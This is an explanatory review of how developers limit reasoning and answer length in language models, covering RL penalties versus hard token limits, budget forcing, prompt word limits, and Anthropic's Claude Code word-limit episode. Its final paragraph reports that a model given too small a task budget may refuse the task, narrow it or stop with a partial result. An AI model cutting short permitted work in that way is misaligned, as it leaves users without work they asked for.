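Liu, Dong and colleagues also counted the steps in the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME-24 answers, treating each paragraph as a step. Right answers fell from 245 steps to 108, and wrong ones from 736 to 131. The share of right answers was a little over half both before and after, so wrong answers account for nearly four-fifths of the drop. Much of what the limit removed was long work in answers that a checker would have marked wrong at any length.

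That benefits a reader who pays for tokens, but it overstates how far successful reasoning can shrink. It also fits the earlier finding that wrong answers account for much of the growth in length. The number of words such as "But", "Wait" and "Hmm" also fell, from 207 per answer to 51.

Pardinas and colleagues trained Apriel-Reasoner under a 16,000-token limit, with a penalty for responses that came close to it. They found that on AIME, Apriel-Reasoner used about as many steps as the model they started from, but each step in its correct answers was about 35% shorter.

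### Target lengths and other penalties

The repairs might help penalties as much as they help limits. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter model with the DLER recipe under each of four length rules, all with a target of 4,000 tokens. The rules were truncation, Laser's bonus for correct answers within the target, a penalty that follows a cosine curve, and L1-Max, which gives a correct answer more reward the further it falls below the target.

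The DLER paper compares accuracy and answer length on three tests. Models trained with DLER made up the whole frontier, the set of results that no other result beat on both measures. Changing the length rule made a model's answers shorter and less accurate or longer and more accurate, but did not move the model beyond the frontier. Models trained with DLER's method and Laser's length rule were more accurate than the published Laser models at a similar or shorter length. The training method mattered more than the choice between a hard limit and these penalties.

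Truncation's one clear advantage was that it needed less compute. The system can stop generating at 4,000 tokens, while the other rules need the full answer to score it. But the comparison used only one base model and one target length. Every penalty it tested was built around a target, so it provides little evidence about a flat per-token penalty.

L1-Max came from an attempt to let users choose the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target between 100 and 4,000 tokens in each training prompt. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to match the target exactly, deducting 0.0003 points for every token it was off. A miss of 1,000 tokens cost 0.3 points, and a right answer that missed by 3,333 scored no better than a wrong one exactly on target. They then turned the target into a maximum with the reward

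$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}] \cdot \operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}} - n(y)) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big).$$

A correct answer earns 0.5 at the target length, more if shorter and less if longer. Despite the word "maximum", this is a penalty over a range of lengths around the target. DLER's results show that GRPO can also learn from a sharp cut-off, although Aggarwal and Welleck thought it needed a gradual penalty like this one.

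The exact version came within about 3% of the requested length on average in mathematics, but missed by 20–40% in other subjects. Its accuracy was about one percentage point below that of the same model trained with a 4,000-token limit and no length targets. This comparison is fairer than most because both models had further training. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the model without targets, and often used far fewer tokens than the exact version because it could stop early on easy problems.

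Longer targets are harder to teach. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that L1-Max trained steadily when answers could have up to 4,096 tokens, but that its rewards fluctuated when the maximum was 16,384, because the model saw few examples near any one target. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the South Korean company NAVER that used only five targets, between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, to speed up learning. NAVER trained it for about 300 steps on the exact version and 100 on L1-Max.

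### Several problems under one budget

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a hard limit to several problems at once. The model receives three problems in one prompt and must solve them all within a shared budget of, for example, 5,120 tokens. It earns up to two points, depending on the share of problems it solves, and one point for correct formatting. The reward has no length term, but a model that uses 4,000 tokens on the first problem has only 1,120 left for the other two.

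The researchers then tested the models on one problem at a time, with up to 32,768 tokens available.

| Test | 1.5B model, accuracy | 1.5B model, change in tokens | 4B model, accuracy | 4B model, change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 | 40.0% → 33.3% | −63% | 70.0% → 83.3% | −16% |
| AMC23 | 85.0% → 87.5% | −54% | 97.5% → 100.0% | −32% |
| Minerva | 43.4% → 48.5% | −54% | 66.2% → 68.4% | −27% |
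| MATH-500 | 91.4% → 87.6% | −40% | 97.0% → 97.4% | −28% |
| OlympiadBench | 62.1% → 62.9% | −58% | 83.3% → 85.2% | −18% |

The savings are large, but the paper's description of them as a "free lunch" fits the larger model better than the smaller one. On AIME-25, one model solved four more problems and the other solved two fewer, so chance could explain much of the change. The smaller model solved 19 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500, which is firmer evidence of a loss.

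Yang and colleagues also trained models with a length penalty, subtracting the answer's length, as a fraction of the maximum length, from the reward. These models collapsed whether accuracy was worth two points or five, learning to write as little as possible and solving almost nothing. Yang and colleagues conclude that hard constraints "fundamentally outperform" penalties, because a penalty reduces the reward with every token, including those needed to reach the answer.

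The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the collapse was a failure to learn what the reward favoured. Even at full length, a completely correct response would have earned two points after the penalty in one setting and five in the other, while an empty response would have earned nothing. The failure probably happened because the penalty applied to both right and wrong answers. When every attempt in a group solves the same number of problems, their rewards differ only by length, so training favours the shortest even if all of them are wrong. As answers get shorter, fewer succeed, and more groups end up tied in this way.

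Other penalties avoid this problem by applying only to correct answers or only to tokens above a target. Several of them trained stably under DLER's recipe, and Laser and L1 had worked without it. Yang and colleagues tried one design at two settings, both with the same weight on length. They also describe the penalty as an addition to their reward, which suggests that the penalised models still had the shared budget. If so, the experiment shows that a crude penalty can ruin training under a budget, but it doesn't test a penalty used in place of a budget.

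It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the budget. Working on three problems at once may itself lead a model to use fewer tokens on each. Even before this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens per AIME-25 problem when given three at once, though its accuracy also halved. A model trained on single problems under an equally tight limit would separate the two effects, but the paper's main comparisons don't include one.

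### Limits that depend on difficulty

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested whether a lower token limit would suffice for easy problems. They trained their DLER models for another 150 steps with a limit of 2,000 tokens on problems that the model solved at least half the time, and 4,000 on the rest. The smaller model's answers became 15% shorter with little change in accuracy. The larger model's became 10% shorter, and its AIME-24 score fell from 55.6% to 53.9%, which could be chance. The limit for hard problems was no higher than before, so the experiment did not test whether raising it would help, which is the obvious remedy if a single limit mostly hurts them.

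Liu, Zhou and colleagues set separate length targets for easy, medium and hard problems. About every 20 steps, they use a sample of about 500 problems to estimate how many complete, correct answers a possible target would leave at each level, and they update the targets accordingly. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised AIME-24 accuracy by 6.1 points and cut tokens by 63%.

The cleanest test of adjusting for difficulty combined a length penalty with a hard limit. Pardinas and colleagues trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, logic puzzles, instruction-following and function calls, always with a 16,000-token limit. One version had a fixed penalty near the limit, while the other reduced that penalty for correct answers to problems the model rarely solved.

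| Test | Before training | Fixed penalty | Penalty adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 tokens | 78.3%, 11,300 tokens |
| GPQA (science) | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 68.9%, 4,500 tokens | 69.8%, 5,800 tokens |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 76.4%, 3,500 tokens | 75.6%, 1,500 tokens | 77.3%, 1,900 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens | 67.7%, 7,000 tokens | 70.8%, 7,400 tokens |

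The adjusted penalty was more accurate on all four tests, and on AIME-25 it used only 2% more tokens. On the problems that were hardest for the fixed-penalty model, the adjusted-penalty model wrote more and raised accuracy from 10% to 22%. Pardinas and colleagues did not compare their method with DLER, so the table can't show whether the fixed penalty would have done as well with better training.

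### The strongest results for penalties

Some penalties are aimed at the wasteful parts of an answer. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) split the reasoning into chunks and measured how much each one raised the probability the model assigned to the known correct answer. Most chunks raised it little or not at all. An answer longer than the median correct answer in its group is penalized in proportion to the excess, and most of the penalty is applied to the chunks that raised the probability least.

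Suppose an answer has 3,000 tokens, the median length is 2,000, and the total penalty is 0.5 points. If the answer has two chunks, typical settings for the formula would assign 0.37 points of the penalty to a chunk that added nothing and 0.13 to one that raised the log-probability of the right answer by 1. Across five tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 64% shorter, and its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. The method estimates how useful each step is, but it doesn't estimate bias in the reward, and it requires the right answer.

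Tan and colleagues also trained a second model to find the sentence where the reasoning first reaches the right result, then weakened the reinforcement for everything after it. If the model then rechecks itself four times, those later tokens get 57% of the usual reinforcement. A separate penalty on long correct answers is larger when most attempts at the problem succeed.

They also noticed that comparing answers within a group can reward wrong answers and penalize correct ones. If three attempts run over the limit and score −1, and a fourth finishes with a wrong answer and scores 0, the wrong answer scores above the average and becomes more probable. A long correct answer can also score below the average in a group of shorter correct ones. Their method keeps the advantage positive for every finished correct answer and at or below zero for every wrong one. Plain truncation gives unfinished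 and wrong answers the same score, which avoids the first problem but not the second, as attempt C in the worked group showed.

A simpler approach makes the penalty fade as answers get longer. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, gave each correct answer a reward of

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{n^{\gamma}}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 4 and $\gamma$ at 0.5, shortening an answer from 600 tokens to 300 earns an extra 0.068 points, while shortening one from 10,000 to 7,000 earns 0.008. The pressure to shorten was therefore greatest on easy problems. On school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model cut its answers from 1,629 tokens to 218, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME-24, its answers shrank less and its accuracy did not fall.

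Several of these studies used the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the same AIME-24 problems, which allows a rough comparison.

| Training | Measured by | Accuracy before and after | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length penalty | Tan and colleagues | 49.6% → 55.0% | 10,670 → 9,913 |
| Hard limit of 4,000 with DLER | Liu, Dong and colleagues | 55.4% → 55.6% | 13,241 → 3,230 |
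| L1-Max | Li, Li and colleagues | 52.3% → 44.5% | 10,579 → 4,139 |
| Laser with targets by difficulty | Li, Li and colleagues | 52.3% → 55.6% | 10,579 → 6,108 |
| Penalty divided among steps | Li, Li and colleagues | 52.3% → 56.5% | 10,579 → 5,744 |
| Difficulty-aware penalty with less weight on rechecking | Tan and colleagues | 49.6% → 52.7% | 10,670 → 6,580 |
| Penalty that fades with length | Ling and colleagues | 54.7% → 55.7% | 12,816 → 9,056 |

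The starting scores differ because the researchers tested the model in different ways, so the changes within each row are more informative than the final scores. The hard limit removed 76% of the tokens, more than any penalty. Some penalties improved accuracy more, but none exceeded the 5.4 points that ordinary GRPO gained with almost no shortening. The table therefore doesn't show that shorter reasoning makes a model more accurate. The test also has only 30 problems, too few to rank methods that are a few points apart.

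The rows also overlap more than their labels show, because most of these penalties worked alongside a hard limit. Ling and colleagues stopped every answer at 2,000 tokens in training, and Tan and colleagues stopped theirs at 16,000. This combination is similar to the penalty with a high cap that did well in the earlier worked example.

### Problems without an answer key

All these experiments compare hard budgets with hand-designed penalties on problems with checkable answers. None compares a budget with a learned correction, such as a fitted curve or nulling, on open-ended answers where a reward model favours length. The wider literature on shortening reasoning also concentrates on checkable problems. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, list the test sets used to evaluate dozens of methods, and with a few exceptions these are mathematics,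 code and other questions with known answers.

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* describes a task closer to the open-ended case, because several predictions of a shopper's next search may be equally reasonable. The reward combines how well the prediction matches the shopper's actual search, how well the shopper's past behaviour supports it, and the verdict of an AI judge, which doesn't see how long the reasoning was. The developers trained the same starting model with different rewards.

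| Reward | Quality score | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65.5% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 62 |
| Quality minus a fixed length penalty | 64.8% | 0 |
| Penalty only above a fixed budget, and only for good answers | 74.0% | 42 |
| Full method, with a budget for each input | 78.6% | 14 |

The fixed penalty seemed to work at first, when the model scored 72.8% for quality with a median of six reasoning tokens, but the model then stopped reasoning altogether. Its searches became more fluent than those of the model trained on quality alone (0.81 against 0.76). The score for how well they fitted the shopper's behaviour fell from 0.76 to 0.39, a decline that a judge scoring only the wording would have missed.

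The third reward restored quality, but it changed two things at once. It exempted text within a budget from the length penalty, and it applied the penalty only to answers that had already passed a quality test. The developers credit the quality test, but their experiment can't show whether the budget alone would have been enough. The budget was also soft, because the system reduced the reward for reasoning beyond it but did not cut the reasoning off.

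## Length limits set when the model writes

Developers can also limit length when the model writes, without changing the reward or the model's weights. These limits differ in whether they guarantee the output's length and in how much information about the limit the model receives.

| Limit | What the model has to go on | Does it always hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum token count | Nothing | Yes |
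| Maximum with a warning just before it | Notice that an interruption may come, but not when | Yes |
| Forced end of reasoning | Nothing until the end marker appears in its text | Yes, for the reasoning |
| Number in the prompt | The limit, but no count of the text so far | No |
| Countdown | The limit and the number of tokens left | No |

### Cutting the text off

With a maximum token count, the software that runs the model stops it after a set number of tokens. Unless the prompt mentions the limit, the model writes as it would without one, so a long response is cut off partway. On a reasoning problem, the missing part usually includes the answer.

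*An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this plain cut with one that warns the model first, using 30 open models. The prompt told the model to answer at once if the words "Time's Up!" interrupted it. The software inserted those words 25 tokens before the limit, followed by the start of a sentence stating the final answer. Both methods kept to the budget exactly, but the warning produced more correct answers under tight budgets. The gap closed once the budget was loose enough.

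The position of the answer in the text also affected accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with the warning, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500).

| Order the prompt asked for | GSM8K, 50 tokens | GSM8K, 150 tokens | MATH-500, 100 tokens | MATH-500, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, then the answer | 36.2% | 56.3% | 38.4% | 46.2% |
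| Brief analysis and answer, then detail | 47.8% | 76.1% | 44.0% | 53.2% |
| Quick answer, then a check | 57.6% | 88.8% | 50.2% | 60.4% |

With 4,096 tokens and the step-by-step prompt, the model scored 95.9% and 81.0%. A limit of 150 tokens therefore lowered its school mathematics score by about 40 points when the answer came last and 7 when it came first. Answering first did not help every model. Gemma 2 9B did slightly better with the step-by-step prompt at 150 tokens, and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained little because they began by reasoning regardless of the prompt.

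Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones under tight limits because they took longer to reach the answer. With a 150-token limit and step-by-step reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 solved 48.1% of the school problems, while the 14-billion-parameter version solved 39.0%. Without a tight limit, the larger model gave longer and more accurate answers. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rankings matter less than the reason for them. Sun and colleagues counted only right answers, but Chen and Li's experiment showed that making a model answer early also produces more wrong answers.

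### Forcing the reasoning to end or continue

Reasoning models produce a special token when they finish reasoning and turn to the answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used that token to control length, a method they call budget forcing. To impose a maximum, the software inserts the token, and the model answers from the reasoning it has so far. To impose a minimum, the software blocks the token and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then counted again after "Wait" and found three.

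"s1: Simple test-time scaling" tested a limit on reasoning length enforced as the model writes, and compared it with limits stated in the prompt. The tests used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning.

| Method | Test runs that kept to the limit | Best AIME-24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 56.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | 40.0% |
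| Limit on reasoning steps in the prompt | 60% | 36.7% |
| Request for short or long reasoning | 50% | 36.7% |

The first three rows cover only five runs each, so the 40% is two runs out of five. The last row covers two runs. Muennighoff and colleagues report that their model could not reliably count tokens even after being trained to.

Limiting the number of steps hardly changed the total number of tokens. Each step was supposed to take about 100 tokens, but when the prompt allowed fewer steps, the model wrote longer ones. Economists had responded to a page limit in a similar way, by fitting more text on each page.

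Budget forcing is more dependable for setting a maximum length than a minimum. A cap of about 30,000 tokens slightly improved two of three test scores, because it forced a model stuck in a loop to give its best guess. Adding "Wait" to extend the reasoning raised AIME-24 accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7%, but that is only two more problems out of 30, and the gain levelled off after about six repetitions. Blocking the end marker too often could also send the model into loops. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested one added "Wait" with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and accuracy rose only from 44.9% to 45.6%.

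Muennighoff and colleagues also tried generating answers repeatedly until one fell under the limit. Keeping the reasoning below 3,500 tokens took an average of 655 attempts per question. Accuracy was higher under tighter limits. They suggest this is because the short attempts had started on the right track, while the long ones had gone wrong and backtracked. *The Virtues of Brevity* similarly found that picking the shortest of several solutions can work about as well as taking the most common answer.

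Picking a short answer is different from making a model write one. *From Long to Short* (2025) stated a maximum number of steps in the prompt and sampled many answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. As the maximum fell, the model met the limit but became less accurate, and wrong answers came to make up most of the shorter ones. A link between brevity and accuracy in unrestricted text is therefore not evidence that a limit will improve accuracy.

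### Why models miss a stated word count

A prompt that asks for 100 words does not give the model a running count of the words it has written. The model also writes in tokens, which do not match words one for one, and it has to end the text sensibly at the requested length.

Models used to be poor at counting words, even in sentences they were given. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) tested 11 models on the lengths of sentences of one to ten words. The models were right at least 95% of the time for one or two words, but less than 20% of the time, on average, for ten. They were asked for the number of "tokens" but scored on the number of words, so some of the errors may have been misunderstandings. As a remedy, the paper has the model write a countdown into its text, so that it only has to continue a visible sequence.

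Newer models count far better. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Fable 5 correctly counted the items in lists of almost every length up to 317, then began to fail within a narrow range of lengths. But changing the items or the separator between them could shift a model's limit severalfold, so a model that counts one kind of list well may count another badly. Counting a finished list is also easier than planning a paragraph of exactly 100 words.

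The wording of a request can also affect whether a model meets a length limit. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) asked small models for answers of exactly five words. GPT-4o mini met the target with "Photosynthesis converts sunlight into food", but wrote six words when given a longer version of the same instruction. Another rewording led Claude Haiku 4.5 to add a pointless "here" to a correct five-word answer about Jupiter. These are selected failures, so they do not show how often rewording matters.

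A minimum length seems easier to meet, at least for larger models. On *LIFEBench* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 96.8 out of 100 when the instruction set a minimum, and about the same (96.5) when the model reasoned first.

### Training on instructions that contain limits

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) measured how often models exceeded a maximum length. They added a word limit to 802 prompts from AlpacaEval. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large had given to that prompt without a limit. A later version of GPT-4 Turbo went over the limit 49.3% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 37.0% and Llama 3 70B 10.2%. All these models are now old, and the rates do not show how far the answers overran, because even one extra word counted as a violation.

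One likely cause was that models had seen few length instructions in training. Yuan and colleagues found few in the preference data that developers had released, so they made their own examples from ordinary preference pairs. Suppose raters preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one. One new pair adds a limit of 210 words, which both answers meet, and keeps the preference. A second adds a limit between the two lengths, such as 150 words, which only the shorter answer meets, so that answer becomes the preferred one. If raters had originally preferred the shorter answer, it is preferred in both new pairs.

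They trained Llama 2 70B with DPO on both the original and new pairs, then compared the result with models trained using ordinary DPO and R-DPO, which adds a fixed length penalty.

| Training | Answers over the stated limit | Win rate with a limit | Average words with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 211 |
| R-DPO with the stronger penalty | 45.0% | 7.7% | 187 |
| DPO with length instructions | 7.1% | 13.6% | 220 |

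The penalty shortened answers whether or not the prompt asked for brevity, but many still broke the limit. The model trained on length instructions kept to limits when it had them. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth, it still broke fewer than 10% of them, while the DPO model broke almost all. Without a limit, it wrote slightly more than the DPO model, so someone still has to state a sensible limit for this training to control verbosity. Results for other starting models were mixed, and two of the four wrote less without a limit than their DPO counterparts.

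An answer over the limit lost automatically, and nearly all the improvement in win rate came from more answers keeping to the limit. Dividing each win rate by the share of answers that complied gives about 13%, 14% and 15%, so the compliant answers were about equally good, although they answered somewhat different sets of prompts.

Yuan and colleagues also used stated length limits to test AlpacaEval's adjustment for length. They asked one model for answers of different lengths, and its adjusted win rate varied between 23% and 29%. They interpreted this as a weakness in the adjustment, but some of the variation could reflect real differences in quality if some lengths serve readers better than others.

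### Brevity and large models' mistakes

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) provides evidence in favor of stated limits. Asking for brief answers raised large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% on a small and unusual set of problems.

Hakim first ran 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115, or 7.7%, on which models with at most 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion. He then gave only those 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without a request for brevity. For mathematics, he asked for a solution in under 50 words. The large models' median response fell from 197 tokens to 78, so they largely complied, although nothing enforced the limit. The small models lost 3.1 points. When the prompt allowed no explanation, the large models scored 61.7%, which was worse than when they could reason briefly.

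| Test | Problems | Small models' lead without a limit | Small models' lead with brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
| MMLU-STEM (science) | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |

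The reversals in the paper's title come from the first two rows, which cover 24 problems. These problems were chosen because large models had failed them, so almost any new prompt would be likely to improve the results, since some of the original failures will have been chance results of the old prompt. The four large models also tended to be especially wordy, so Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

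He did not test brevity on the other 1,370 problems. If brevity had no effect there, a gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of the problems would raise overall accuracy by 2 points. A loss of 2.2 points on the rest would cancel the gain.

The brief prompts changed more than length. The ordinary multiple-choice prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief one asked for the letter and a one-sentence explanation. This made the answer easier for the grading software to find, and the software marked a response wrong if it found no answer. Hakim checked 200 random responses and found that the software had read 98.5% correctly, but failures could be more common on problems chosen because large models scored badly. BoolQ's ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and BoolQ is the only test where the gap did not shrink. Hakim's explanation is that reading comprehension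 needs elaboration, but the result also fits the grading explanation. The experiment therefore shows that changing the prompt led to many more answers being marked correct, but not how much of that improvement was due to brevity.

### The word limits in Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic briefly added explicit word limits to Claude Code, its widely used coding agent, which reads files, edits them and runs tests through a series of tool calls. A new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be verbose, which the company said made it smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic tried to reduce the verbosity through training and product design, and also added a line with the limits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request.

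Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* quotes the instruction, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and continued, "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail." The exception applies only to final responses. A model that needed 60 words between tool calls to work out what a failed test meant had no stated permission to use them, unless it did so in its separate reasoning.

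Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, saw no loss of quality, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. By then, users had been complaining about Claude Code for more than a month. While investigating, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

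Most of the complaints had other causes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence, but users noticed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn instead, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Both problems were over before the word limits began, so complaints from March are not evidence about the limits.

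The line-by-line tests are better evidence, but still limited. Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but does not name the evaluation, give a margin of error or explain how the limits did harm. The text between tool calls may have served partly as working notes, as reasoning does. It is clearer that the first set of tests was too narrow, much as MMLU alone would have missed the damage from Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence.

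InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reported the limits but omitted the exception for tasks that need more detail. It also cited a Reddit user who said that instructions to be concise were still in the prompt after the reversal, and that a script to counteract them improved the output. The script targeted five suspected faults at once, including advice against re-reading files, so the improvement can't be credited to removing a word limit, although InfoQ took the user's account as support for Anthropic's diagnosis.

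### Length settings at the end of 2026

Developers now mostly offer a choice of effort level instead of an exact length. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels for its current models, from low to max, and calls them "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". OpenAI uses the same five names for GPT-6.1 Sol, with medium as the default. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* says that letting Claude decide how much to think reliably works better than giving it a fixed budget of thinking tokens. This claim fits the earlier argument that a single cap works poorly for a mix of easy and hard questions, but AWS sells access to these models and gives no figures there.

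Lowering the effort setting is a poor way to shorten the answer itself. According to Anthropic, effort barely changes the length of replies on Claude Fable 5.2, so users who want a shorter reply should ask for one in the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* likewise lists separate parameters for verbosity and reasoning. Lower effort can also save tokens because the model does less work. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, it reads fewer files, checks less and asks the user for help sooner.

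A maximum token count can still set a hard limit. On Claude, it covers both reasoning and reply, so a model that reasons for too long may run out of tokens before it answers.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a newer option, in beta on some models, that addresses the counting problem. The developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for a whole task, and the model receives a running countdown of the tokens left. If it starts with 100,000 tokens, spends 5,000 on reasoning and a tool call, and then receives a 2,800-token result, 92,200 remain. The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt. For a guaranteed limit, Anthropic recommends also setting a maximum token count.

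If a visible budget is clearly too small for the task, the model may also refuse the task, narrow it sharply or stop with a partial result. Anthropic therefore advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, and to set the first budget near the 99th percentile, where it would affect about one task in a hundred.
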